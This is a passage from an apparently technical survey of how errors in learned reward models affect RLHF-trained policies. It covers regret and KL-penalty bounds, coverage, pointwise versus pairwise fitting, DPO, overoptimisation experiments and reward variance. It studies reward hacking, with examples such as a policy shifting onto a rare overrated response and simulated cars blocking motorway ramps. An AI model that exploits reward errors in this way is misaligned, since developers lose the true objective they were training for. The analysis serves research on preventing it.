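These results are more encouraging than the theorems about heavy tails, but they cover only right-or-wrong answers and moderate values of N. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool of responses can rule out a fall in true reward at larger N. A defect confined to the top 0.01% of scores would hardly affect the best of 256 responses, because a pool of that size has less than a 3% chance of containing such a response. A pool of 10,000 has a 63% chance.

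## How reward error becomes loss in the trained policy

An error in the learned reward does harm only if it changes the policy's responses. Errors therefore matter most on the responses the best policy would give and on those the trained policy gives instead.

### Underrating the best policy and overrating the chosen one

Write J(π, r) for the average of reward r over policy π's responses. Let π_best be the policy with the highest average true reward and π_top the one with the highest average proxy reward. The regret of π_top is J(π_best, r*) − J(π_top, r*). Adding and subtracting the two proxy averages splits it into three parts:

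[J(π_best, r*) − J(π_best, r̂)] + [J(π_best, r̂) − J(π_top, r̂)] + [J(π_top, r̂) − J(π_top, r*)].

The middle part is never positive, because no policy has a higher average proxy reward than π_top. Dropping it gives

regret ≤ E_best[−e] + E_top[e],

where the averages run over the responses of π_best and π_top. The first term is the amount by which the proxy underrates the best policy, and the second is the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. A prompt-only shift lowers one term as much as it raises the other. If training falls short of the highest possible proxy reward, the shortfall is added to the bound. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, use a decomposition of this kind to compare training methods.

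In the jumper question, A is truly 1.0 units better than B. If the learned gap is 0.20 in B's favour, the policy gives B. Its regret is 1.0, and the bound is the error in the gap, 1.2. If the learned gap is 0.10 in A's favour, the error is still 0.90, but the policy gives A and its regret is zero.

If the proxy's error is at most ε in either direction for every response, regret is at most 2ε. No smaller bound holds in general. If A is 2ε better than B, the proxy can score A too low by ε and B too high by ε. The two then tie, and the policy may give B.

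### Loss under the KL penalty

Let π* be the best policy for the KL-penalised objective with the true reward r*, and π̂ the best with the learned reward r̂. Any policy π falls short of the best possible value under r* by β·KL(π ‖ π*), as derived in the first section. Training on r̂ instead of r* therefore loses β·KL(π̂ ‖ π*), a result Shi and colleagues also note.

A bound on this loss follows in three steps. First, for a single prompt, the two closed forms give

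π̂(y) = π*(y)·exp(e(y)/β)/E_{π*}[exp(e/β)].

Second, let q_t be the best policy under the penalty for the reward r* + t·e, so that q_0 is π* and q_1 is π̂. Define φ(t) = log E_{π*}[exp(t·e/β)]. Its first derivative is the mean of e/β under q_t, and its second derivative is the variance. Taking the logarithm of π̂/π* and averaging over π̂ gives KL(π̂ ‖ π*) = φ′(1) − φ(1). Since φ(0) = 0, integration by parts turns this into the integral of t·φ″(t) from 0 to 1, so

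loss = (1/β)·∫ t·Var_{q_t}(e) dt, from t = 0 to 1.

Third, a quantity that always lies between −ε and ε has a variance of at most ε², and the integral of t from 0 to 1 is 1/2. The loss is therefore at most ε²/(2β).

With ε = 0.1, the new bound is 0.005 for β = 1 and 0.05 for β = 0.1. The 2ε bound also applies to the penalised objective, because the KL terms cancel in the decomposition, but it gives 0.2 in both cases. The new bound is smaller whenever ε is below 4β.

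The exact formula also suggests judging a reward model by the variance of its error under the trained policy, since for small errors the loss is roughly this variance divided by 2β. Shi and colleagues propose nearly the same measure. They average the squared error in the reward gap between two responses drawn from the trained policy, which gives twice the variance. A test on the reference policy's responses measures the variance under a different distribution.

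#### Two yardsticks

Regret and penalised loss can move in opposite directions. In the jumper example, suppose π₀ gives A and B equally often, the true gap is 1.0 and the learned gap is 0.10. The last column of the table compares the trained policy with one that always gives A.

| β | A's share when trained on r* | A's share when trained on r̂ | Loss in the penalised objective | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
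| 10 | 52.5% | 50.2% | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 52.5% | 0.096 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | 73.1% | 0.21 | 0.27 |

At β = 10, neither reward moves the policy far from an even split, so the penalised loss is tiny even though the policy still gives the worse answer about half the time. At β = 0.1, the policy gives A more often, but it falls much further short of what the true reward would have achieved at the same β. A small penalised loss means only that the learned reward did nearly as well as the true one would have under the same penalty. The policy may still miss most of the available reward because of the penalty.

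After a prompt-only shift, the errors in this example are −0.45 for A and +0.45 for B, so the bound ε²/(2β) is 0.101 at β = 1. The actual loss, 0.096, is close to the bound.

### A rare response that scores highly

Both bounds require a limit on the proxy reward's error on every possible response, but tests of reward models measure average error. Suppose every response to a prompt has a true reward of 0. The proxy reward is also 0 for every response except one, which has a proxy reward of 5 and a probability of 1 in 10,000 under π₀. That response adds only 25/10,000 = 0.0025 to the mean squared error.

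Under the KL penalty, the trained policy gives this response with probability

0.0001·exp(5/β)/(0.9999 + 0.0001·exp(5/β)).

This probability is 1.5% at β = 1. At β = 0.5 it is 69%, almost 7,000 times the response's original probability. Best-of-N with N = 100 would return the response 1% of the time.

The policy loses no true reward in this example because every response is equally good, but it is still penalized for moving away from π₀. If the rare response had a true reward of −5 and still scored 5, the mean squared error would be 0.01, and the policy at β = 0.5 would lose 3.4 units of true reward on average. Developers would probably not notice the problem in advance, because 10,000 comparisons between responses drawn from π₀ would include the rare response only about twice.

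### Coverage

Coverage measures how well the reference policy's responses represent another policy's. For a policy π, define

C(π) = E_π[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)].

A high coefficient C(π) means poor coverage. If π always gives the same response to a prompt, C(π) is 1 divided by that response's probability under π₀. A policy that always gives the rare response above has C = 10,000, and π₀ itself has C = 1.

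Let γ be the standard deviation of the reward error under π₀, measured within each prompt. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|E_π[e] − E_{π₀}[e]| ≤ γ·√(C(π) − 1).

In the example, γ is 0.05 and √(C − 1) is about 100, so the inequality allows an average error of 5, which is the actual error of the rare response. Applying it to both terms of the regret decomposition gives

regret ≤ γ·[√(C(π_best) − 1) + √(C(π_top) − 1)].

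Developers do not know beforehand which response will score highest. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses C_all, the worst coverage coefficient among all responses that some reward function in the model's class could rank first. Always taking the highest-scoring response has a regret of at most 2γ·√(C_all − 1). A pessimistic method, which lowers the scores of poorly covered policies (see the section on correction methods), needs only the best policy to be well covered. Suppose γ = 0.05 and the best response has a probability of 1/10 under π₀, but the reward model could also rank first one with a probability of 1/10,000. The regret bound is then about 10 for always taking the highest-scoring response and 0.3 for the pessimistic method.

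These coefficients are hard to use for whole texts. A particular 100-token answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ if each token has a probability of one half. A useful bound therefore has to rely on similar answers having similar errors, so that evidence about one answer limits the error on another.

Limiting how far the policy moves also keeps the coefficient small. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely, so its coefficient is at most N. With γ = 0.05 and N = 100, selection can raise the average error by at most 0.5.

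### Learning from ratings or from differences

Some developers have a numerical rating for each response, and can fit a reward model either to the ratings or to the differences between them. Lee and colleagues compare the two approaches on data with many prompts and several rated responses to each. The pointwise method minimises the squared error in each predicted rating. The pairwise method minimises the squared error in the predicted difference between two responses to the same prompt.

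The analysis assumes that the true reward is f*(x, y) + b*(x), where the reward model can represent f* but b* can be any function of the prompt. For example, raters may give higher ratings to every answer about an easy subject. Because b* depends only on the prompt, it cancels when the rewards of two responses to the same prompt are subtracted. The pointwise method still has to fit b*, and trying to do so may distort the comparison between responses.

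One of their proofs uses an example with two prompts and two answers. With rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 16, they are:

| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 14 | 12 |
| Prompt 2 | 2 | 0 |

The first answer is better by 2 on both prompts. But the reference policy gives it only 25% of the time on prompt 1, where rewards are high, and 75% of the time on prompt 2. Its average rating is therefore 0.25 × 14 + 0.75 × 2 = 5, and the second answer's is 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 0 = 9.

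The class contains two candidate reward functions, and neither can depend on the prompt. The first has the correct difference between the answers, and the second predicts the average ratings, 5 and 9. The second fits the ratings better, so with enough prompts the pointwise method almost certainly selects it. The resulting policy gives the worse answer to both prompts and has a regret of 2. The pairwise method selects the first function as soon as one prompt in the data has ratings for both answers.

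For any finite class of reward functions, the bound on the pointwise method's squared error includes twice the smallest mean squared error that any function in the class can achieve. More data cannot reduce this term, which the pairwise bound does not have. Both bounds contain terms that shrink only as the number of prompts grows, so rating more responses to the same prompts cannot replace rating responses to new prompts.

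Pairwise fitting also discards information. Suppose the reward is known to be θ·(1 + a), where a is 1 for the 1% of responses that have some feature and 0 for the rest. Every rating is then evidence about θ, but the difference between two ratings is evidence only when exactly one of the responses has the feature, which happens in about 2% of pairs. Lee and colleagues prove that for linear reward models, neither method always has the lower error bound. The pairwise method removes the bias from prompt effects, but its estimates can vary more when informative differences are rare.

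Their simulations are consistent with this. With no prompt effect, the pointwise method had lower regret in every simulated problem whose data contained some informative pairs. When they held the share of informative responses at 2% and increased the prompt effect, the pairwise method eventually had lower regret.

They also tested both methods on language-model responses. They took 1,000 prompts with 1,000 responses each, used one of three existing reward models instead of people to supply the ratings, and trained simple linear scorers on 800 of the prompts. With at least 64 rated responses per prompt, the pairwise method had significantly lower regret for all three reward models. With 512, its regret was 10% to 24% lower. Few human datasets have close to 64 ratings per prompt.

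Ordinary preference data already lack the prompt effect, because each choice depends only on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. These results therefore apply mainly to developers deciding whether to turn ratings into pairs. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same tradeoff holds for the Bradley–Terry loss.

### What no learning method can avoid

If the reward model cannot represent the differences between responses correctly, pairwise fitting no longer removes the problem. Lee and colleagues prove a lower bound for this case. Let m be the smallest mean squared error that any reward function in the class can achieve under π₀, K the number of functions in the class, n the number of ratings and R the range of the rewards. For any method of learning a policy, there is a problem with coverage coefficient C on which its expected regret is at least

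(1/48)·[√(C·m) + R·√(C·log₂K/n)].

The theorem requires C to be at least 2, n to be at least C·log₂K, and m to be at most R²/(32C). Both terms grow with the square root of C, but only the second shrinks as ratings accumulate. The bound applies even to methods that never fit a reward model, because the learner may output any policy.

The construction puts the error in rare responses. Each prompt has two possible responses, and π₀ produces one of them with probability 1/C. On half the prompts, every reward function in the class assigns both responses the same reward, but the rare one's true reward is higher or lower by √(2·C·m). With C = 100 and m = 0.02, this difference is 2 units. A learner who has to guess which response is better loses 0.5 units on average over all prompts.

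More data do not help because the construction adds prompts as n grows. With R = 10, the rare response to each of these prompts appears in the data less than once on average, whatever n is. The result concerns the worst case, so a particular dataset may be far easier. A reward model that generalised correctly between prompts could infer the missing differences, but the construction rules this out by making the differences unrelated across prompts.

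### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a third measure, improvement over the reference policy π₀. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ under π₀. They define reward hacking as optimising a policy for such a proxy and getting less true reward than π₀ does. In one example, a traffic simulator rewards a high average speed. The trained cars block the motorway's entry ramps, so traffic already on the road flows freely while the cars on the ramps never move.

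Their guarantee follows from splitting the score into a part that tracks the true reward and a remainder. Let z and ẑ be the true and proxy rewards, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under π₀. The remainder u = ẑ − ρz has mean 0 under π₀, and its variance is

1 + ρ² − 2ρ·ρ = 1 − ρ².

Under another policy π, the average of u is Σ (π − π₀)·u. Multiply and divide each term by √π₀ and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. This gives

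E_π[u] ≤ √((1 − ρ²)·χ²), where χ² = Σ (π − π₀)²/π₀.

The quantity χ², the chi-squared divergence of π from π₀, equals C(π) − 1, so it is another measure of coverage. Substituting u = ẑ − ρz and solving for z gives the guarantee:

E_π[z] ≥ (1/ρ)·[E_π[ẑ] − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)].

The left side is the improvement in average true reward over π₀, in standard deviations. It is positive whenever the rise in average score exceeds the penalty √((1 − ρ²)·χ²).

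The largest possible guarantee grows with the correlation ρ, even though the formula divides by ρ. A policy can raise the average score by at most √χ² standard deviations, so the guarantee is at most √χ²·(1 − √(1 − ρ²))/ρ. The factor multiplying √χ² rises from 0.27 at ρ = 0.5 to 0.63 at ρ = 0.9.

To see how quickly the guarantee stops being useful, suppose ρ = 0.8 and the scores under π₀ are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Training under a KL penalty raises the average score by 1/β, so χ² = exp(1/β²) − 1. The last column gives the actual improvement if the true and proxy rewards are jointly normal.

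| β | Rise in score | χ² | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change if jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| 0.67 | 1.5 | 8.5 | −0.31 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 54 | −2.99 | 1.60 |

When the guarantee is negative, the correlation no longer rules out a fall in the true reward, though the reward may not fall. The rare response shows why the guarantee can't be much stronger. Suppose the true rewards of ordinary responses have a variance of 1 and the proxy scores them perfectly but still overrates the rare response by 5. The correlation is then 0.999. For a policy that always gives the rare response, the rise in score and the penalty are both about 5, so the guaranteed improvement is almost zero, and the actual improvement is zero.

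#### What the guarantee assumes

The policy must not give any response that π₀ never gives, since χ² would then be infinite. Developers also have to know ρ. Estimating it requires evidence from outside the comparisons, as does testing for judgement error.

Shifting the learned reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt lowers its correlation with the true reward across prompts, even though the shift does not harm the trained policy. Subtracting each prompt's average from both rewards fixes this, and the guarantee still holds because training does not change the distribution of prompts.

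The theorem also does not ensure that any policy has a positive guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any ρ between 0 and 1, there is a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a guarantee above zero. Maximising the guarantee is still safe then, because π₀ has a guarantee of zero.

#### Penalising χ² instead of KL

The guarantee is a reason to replace the KL penalty with one proportional to √χ². KL depends on the logarithm of π/π₀ and χ² on the ratio itself, so χ² rises far faster when a policy gives responses that π₀ almost never gives. In the earlier example of a heavy-tailed score, a policy moves 0.001% of its probability onto responses scoring above a million. Its KL divergence is only 0.0003, but its χ² is about 100 million. If the scores have a finite variance, limiting χ² limits the average score, but limiting KL does not.

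Laidlaw and colleagues tested KL and χ² penalties on a language model, with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The reference policy's true reward was 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with the best χ² penalty to 16.94. The last two figures are medians of five runs, and they differ by less than the spread between the KL runs. The researchers used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, which a developer could not do.

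The choice of which distributions the penalty compares matters more in tasks with many steps. The usual penalty compares the actions the policies choose in each situation. The guarantee instead uses the distribution of situations and actions that each policy encounters, because small changes in action can add up to very different situations. In a simulation of insulin treatment where the proxy put weight on the cost of insulin, policies that chose nearly the same doses as π₀ could still let patients' glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

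The true reward there, in thousands, was −72.6 for π₀ and −599 for the policy trained without a penalty. The best χ² penalty on actions gave −74.8, slightly worse than π₀, and the best one on situations and actions gave −47.6. The two penalties are identical for a language model that gives a single response, but they differ for conversations and for agents that use tools.

### Training through a reward model or directly

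DPO has no separate reward model, so errors can enter it differently. Shi and colleagues compare it with the two-stage method, which fits a reward model and then trains a policy on its scores. They assume unlimited comparisons, perfect optimisation and raters who follow the Bradley–Terry formula for the true reward, so there is no judgement error. They evaluate both methods on the penalised objective with the true reward. A model class is misspecified if it does not contain the function that training is meant to find.

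| | Policy class contains π* | Policy class does not contain π* |
|---|---|---|
| Reward class contains r* | Both methods find π* | Two-stage finds the best policy in the class; DPO can do worse |
| Reward class does not contain r* | DPO finds π*; two-stage can do worse | Equal if the classes match; otherwise either can win |

An invented example shows where the differences come from. A prompt has four answers, with true rewards of 0, 1, 8 and 10. The reference policy gives the first two 49% of the time each and the last two 1% each, and β = 1. Consider two flawed sets of rewards:

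- Set P swaps the rewards of the two good answers.
- Set Q swaps the rewards of the two poor ones.

Pairs of poor answers make up 48% of comparisons and pairs of good answers only 0.02%, so P fits raters' choices much better than Q does. But a policy trained on P gives the third answer instead of the fourth 87% of the time, which lowers the penalised objective by 1.5 units. A policy trained on Q almost never gives a poor answer, so Q's error lowers the objective by only 0.003.

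Suppose the reward class contains r*, but the policy class contains only the two policies that correspond to P and Q. The two-stage method learns r* and picks the better policy, Q. DPO picks P, because it chooses the policy whose implied rewards best fit the comparisons. If the reward class contains only P and Q and the policy class is unrestricted, the two-stage method learns P and trains a policy on it, while DPO finds π*. If both classes are limited to P and Q, both methods choose P.

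Online DPO, which collects new comparisons between the current policy's own answers, would avoid the problem in the last case. Once the policy mostly gives the two good answers, most of the informative comparisons are between them, and the fit switches to Q. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can beat both other methods when the two classes match. But they also give a numerical example with a misspecified policy class, where online DPO does worse than the two-stage method even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its objective close to the true one.

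It is unclear which case is most common in practice. Reward models are often smaller than the policies they train, as with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and 175-billion-parameter policy. That suggests a misspecified reward class, which favours DPO. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy class is more likely to be misspecified, because a policy has to represent a harder function. A reward model scores the finished answer, while a policy chooses one token at a time, so its probability for the first token has to account for the rewards of everything that could follow.

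For the same reason, DPO can need more data even when both classes contain the truth. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token answers in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, a practical algorithm that uses this sparsity can learn a reward model with estimation error of order √(k·log d/n). DPO's error is at least of order d/n, because averaging over the possible second tokens makes its target depend on all the features.

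At these two rates, the reward model has the advantage only while n is below about d²/(k·log d), or roughly 29,000 comparisons for d = 1,000 and k = 5, ignoring constants. A slower algorithm reduces the reward model's error to the order of k·log d/n, and the reward model then keeps its advantage at any n.

The researchers used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) in their experiments and treated an existing reward model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. The results matched the theory when only one of the two was weak. When both were weak, the two methods differed, which the researchers attribute to an especially poor reward model. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implied reward when data were scarce.

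## Experiments on reward error, preference data and optimisation

To measure how much reward error harms a policy, researchers need the true reward of many responses, and paying people to judge them all would be too expensive. Most experiments therefore use a large reward model's scores as the true reward. The large model labels pairs of responses, and a smaller reward model trained on those labels becomes the proxy. Researchers can then compute both rewards for any response.

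### True reward that rises and then falls

Later experiments mostly follow the design that Gao and colleagues used in 2022. InstructGPT's reward model stood in for human labellers and labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-N and, separately, PPO without a KL penalty.

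The proxy reward kept rising under both methods, but the true reward peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, these curves fitted the gain in true reward well:

- best-of-N: d·(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-N, the true reward peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak gain is 1.25 at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25, which requires an N of about 1,400. At a divergence of 25, the gain would be zero. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is b·d. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small amounts of training.

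Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the true reward peaked higher and at a larger divergence. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better and gained less, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same.

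Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same proxy reward, so knowing what divergence is safe for one method is little help in judging the other. Adding a KL penalty made training settle earlier, much as early stopping would, but did not raise the true reward at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

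They also varied the amount of preference data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, but training once on 8,000 different ones did. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data gave higher true rewards, but the researchers found no simple formula for the improvement.

#### A stand-in that also makes mistakes

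One of their examples shows what this design leaves out. The prompt is a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| N | Answer chosen by the proxy | Proxy reward | Stand-in's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The tornado answer is an ordinary proxy error, and the experiment counts it as one. But the stand-in also scores the pothole above the sponge, the riddle's usual answer, so the experiment counts a change from sponge to pothole as an improvement.

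This design has no judgement error, because the same scores produce the labels and define the true reward. The curves therefore show only the effect of modelling and estimation error, which Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation. Training on human choices would add judgement error, but the curves don't show how much sooner the true reward would then peak.

### How much reward a set of comparisons can support

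Aouad and colleagues supply the missing law for preference data. In their model, the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ (not the logistic function σ(t) used earlier). Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The reference policy knows nothing about the rewards, so its average reward is μ. Raters compare M pairs, and the trained policy may use those comparisons in any way, as long as its average KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K. Its average true reward then exceeds μ by at most

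σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof bounds the gain twice, once using K and once using M. The first bound uses a general inequality for any quantity f and any distributions P and Q:

E_P[f] ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + log E_Q[exp(f)].

Let P describe the trained policy's choices, let Q describe the reference policy's, and set f = t·(r* − μ) for some positive t. The reference policy's choices are independent of the rewards, so the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

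gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2,

which is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

For the second bound, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is still μ. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt, and the policy can do no better than choose the best of them. The expected maximum of m independent normal draws exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2·log m). A similar argument that allows for a random number of suitable responses gives σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

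The second bound does not depend on the content of the labels, so it would hold even if raters reported exact rewards. The limit comes from how many responses have been looked at. Errors in judgement can only keep a policy further below the bound.

The limit rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. If p is 1%, the limit is 2.3σ with 600 comparisons and 4.2σ with 300,000. Doubling the data to 600,000 comparisons adds only 0.16σ.

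Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-chosen dataset can come close to the upper bound. They compare every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses. This covers far fewer than 2M responses, but it is enough to work out which are best. For fixed p and large K and M, the resulting gain is within a factor of about √2 of the bound.

The bound suggests a KL budget of at most log(1 + 2pM), because the limit stops rising once K exceeds that value. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify at most about 2.3 more units of divergence, which for best-of-N means multiplying N by ten.

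The bound levels off as K grows, whereas the true reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments fell. The expected true reward would not fall if the proxy were the posterior mean discussed earlier, so the fall comes from proxies that estimate the true reward from their data less well than the posterior mean does.

#### The test with a 70B labeller

A reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled responses from a chat model with 4 billion. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each training prompt supplied 300 pairs, and the researchers increased the number of pairs, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. The smallest dataset therefore covered two prompts and the largest 1,000.

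They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, using best-of-N for N up to 8,192. They also reweighted the same responses by their exponentiated scores, which approximates the best policy under a KL penalty. They trained no policies. For each dataset size, they recorded the highest average true reward that any amount of optimisation produced, then fitted curves to these peaks.

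For the 0.6B proxy with clean labels and best-of-N, a constant plus a multiple of √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in the peaks. The figure was 99.0% with log M in place of √(log M), 80.3% with √M and 57.1% with M. The evidence against fast growth is strong for every proxy size and both optimisation methods.

The √(log M) curve fit less closely with noisy labels. The researchers generated these labels with the Bradley–Terry formula, and 33.6% of them differed from the clean ones. With noisy labels, the curve explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variance, less than the 97% to 99% given in the abstract. The researchers tested the 4B proxy only with clean labels.

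The square root in √(log M) is much less certain. For the 0.6B proxy, the fits of √(log M) and log M never differed statistically significantly, and log M fitted slightly better when labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better when labels were clean.

The two curves are hard to tell apart because √(log M) is almost a straight line in log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, deviating by at most about 4% of its total rise over that range. Even at 30 million comparisons, a hundred times the largest dataset, the predictions would differ only modestly. The rise from 600 to 30 million comparisons would be 1.59 times the rise from 600 to 300,000 under √(log M), and 1.74 times under log M.

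A developer also couldn't reach these peaks reliably. Aouad and colleagues found each one from the 70B model's scores, which stand in for the true reward. The law describes what a proxy can achieve if someone who knows the true reward decides when to stop optimising.

The theorem doesn't fully explain the experiments. It allows a gain only from responses that someone has compared, and none of the test responses had been compared. Taken literally, p was therefore zero and the bound allowed no gain. The actual gains came from the proxy generalising from the training prompts to new ones. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of this generalisation but do not estimate it. The experiments therefore support the predicted slow growth more than the mechanism the theory proposes for it.

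### Errors that training ignores and errors that speed it up

The curves above represent the proxy's errors as a single quantity. Shang and colleagues examine which errors change the course of training, and find that some have no effect and a few help.

They study the policy gradient for a single prompt. In the simplest case, each response y has its own parameter θ(y), and its probability π(y) is proportional to exp(θ(y)). If V is the policy's current average score, training changes the parameter at the rate

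π(y)·(r̂(y) − V).

A response therefore attracts probability only if it scores above average, and the pull is weak if the policy rarely gives it.

This makes two kinds of error mostly harmless. If a response scores below the initial average, training lowers its probability, and how far below it scores matters little. The average, V, never falls during training, so the response stays below it. The error does matter if the response is actually the best one. An error on a very improbable response also has almost no effect, because it is multiplied by π(y).

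Shang and colleagues' second result holds only if the probability of such responses is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. In the previous section, a response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 dominated the best policy under a weak KL penalty. Both results can be true, because training may stop long before it reaches that policy.

#### Responses that are good enough to get stuck on

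An error can help when it lowers the score of a mediocre response. One of Shang and colleagues' simulations has five possible responses:

| Response | True reward | Initial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 5% |
| Mediocre | 0.8 | 50% |
| Three poor ones | −1 each | 15% each |

The average true reward is 0. If training uses the true reward, the best response's parameter initially grows at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and the mediocre one's at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The mediocre response's parameter grows so much faster that the probability of the best response falls at first.

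If the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, the average score becomes −0.90. The parameter for the best response then grows at 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, while the parameter for the mediocre response falls at 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the policy moves straight towards the best response.

Shang and colleagues prove a general version for one best response, one mediocre response and any number of others with below-average rewards. If the best response is improbable enough at the start, the helpful error shortens the training time needed to get close to the best reward by an arbitrarily large amount.

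If the best response starts with probability q, training on the true reward takes time of at least order q^(−14/13), while training on the reward with the error takes at most order 1/q. The difference between these times grows without limit as q shrinks, but their guaranteed ratio grows only as q^(−1/13). Leaving constants aside, q has to fall by a factor of 8,192 for this ratio to double. The actual ratio may be larger, since these are only bounds.

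The theorem also assumes exact gradients, no KL penalty and responses that share no features. If the mediocre response resembles the best one, making the mediocre one more likely also makes the best one more likely, so the policy does not necessarily get stuck. If their features point in opposite directions, the delay can be even longer.

The same mechanism makes some moderate errors harmful. A poor response that scores a little above average can slow the policy's improvement even though it never outscores the best response. Accuracy tests give this error the same weight as any other.

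An experiment with automatic checks shows the effect in a language model. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When they gave half the reward for each instruction followed, and one instruction was much easier than the other, the policy sometimes learned only the easy one. When they rewarded only responses that followed both, it learned both in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. With some pairs of instructions, the policy learned both from half rewards even when one started out much easier.

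### Reward variance

A proxy can rank every response correctly and still train a policy slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to low reward variance. Reward variance is the variance of the proxy's scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt, so it reflects how far apart the proxy scores the responses that the policy is likely to give, which ranking accuracy does not measure.

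The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is provably at least of order v^(−1/3), where v is the average reward variance at the start of training. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The result applies to both the true reward and the proxy reward, because a policy that barely changes cannot improve much on either.

Suppose a policy chooses between two responses to each of ten prompts, initially with equal probability, and the better response is worth one unit more. One proxy ranks all ten pairs correctly but scores the better response only 0.02 higher. A second proxy scores the responses 1 apart but ranks two of the ten pairs backwards. On average, the first proxy favours the better response by 0.02 and the second by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so training on the second initially raises the true reward 30 times as fast. With unlimited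 training and no KL penalty, however, a policy trained on the second proxy would end up giving the worse response to two prompts, while one trained on the first would give the better response to all ten.

Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version, in which training with a perfectly accurate reward model is arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would also change their variance, so the researchers put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. The variance then depends on how a proxy spreads its scores across answers. A reward model might score sensible answers far above gibberish but give all sensible answers almost the same score. It would be useful for training a policy that still writes gibberish, but a policy that already writes sensible answers would learn very little from it.

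In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy with higher variance could produce a better policy than training on the true reward. This result applies to a limited amount of training, and gives no reason to prefer the proxy once training has run long enough for its errors to matter.

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which would enlarge the gap of 0.02 in the example. Yet Razin and colleagues report that their theory's implications also hold in practice with GRPO.

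### What ranking accuracy predicts

Developers usually choose a reward model by its ranking accuracy on held-out comparisons. If some ranking errors are harmless, a measure that ignores them should be a better way to choose. Shang and colleagues propose harm-aware accuracy, which counts a wrong ranking as correct when the rejected response scores below the policy's average. For example, if the policy averages 2, the preferred response scores 1 and the rejected one 1.5, the pair counts as correct because neither response would gain probability.

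They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using a separate reward model called ArmoRM as the truth. In one further test, they used a Skywork reward model as the truth instead. From the results they publish for each reward model, one can calculate how well each measure predicted the gain in true reward:

| Policy | Truth | Rank correlation, ordinary accuracy | Rank correlation, harm-aware accuracy |
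|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | ArmoRM | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | ArmoRM | −0.12 | about 0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B | ArmoRM | −0.21 | −0.19 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | ArmoRM | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Skywork | 0.76 | 0.89 |

When ArmoRM is treated as the true reward, harm-aware accuracy clearly helps for the two Llama models and makes almost no difference for the others. For Qwen3 the two measures are nearly identical, because hardly any rejected response scored below that policy's low average. With only 13 reward models, a correlation must exceed about 0.55 to be significantly different from zero, so none of the first four rows is strong evidence of a relationship. Shang and colleagues also tried weighting each comparison by how likely the policy was to produce its responses, which did not help consistently.

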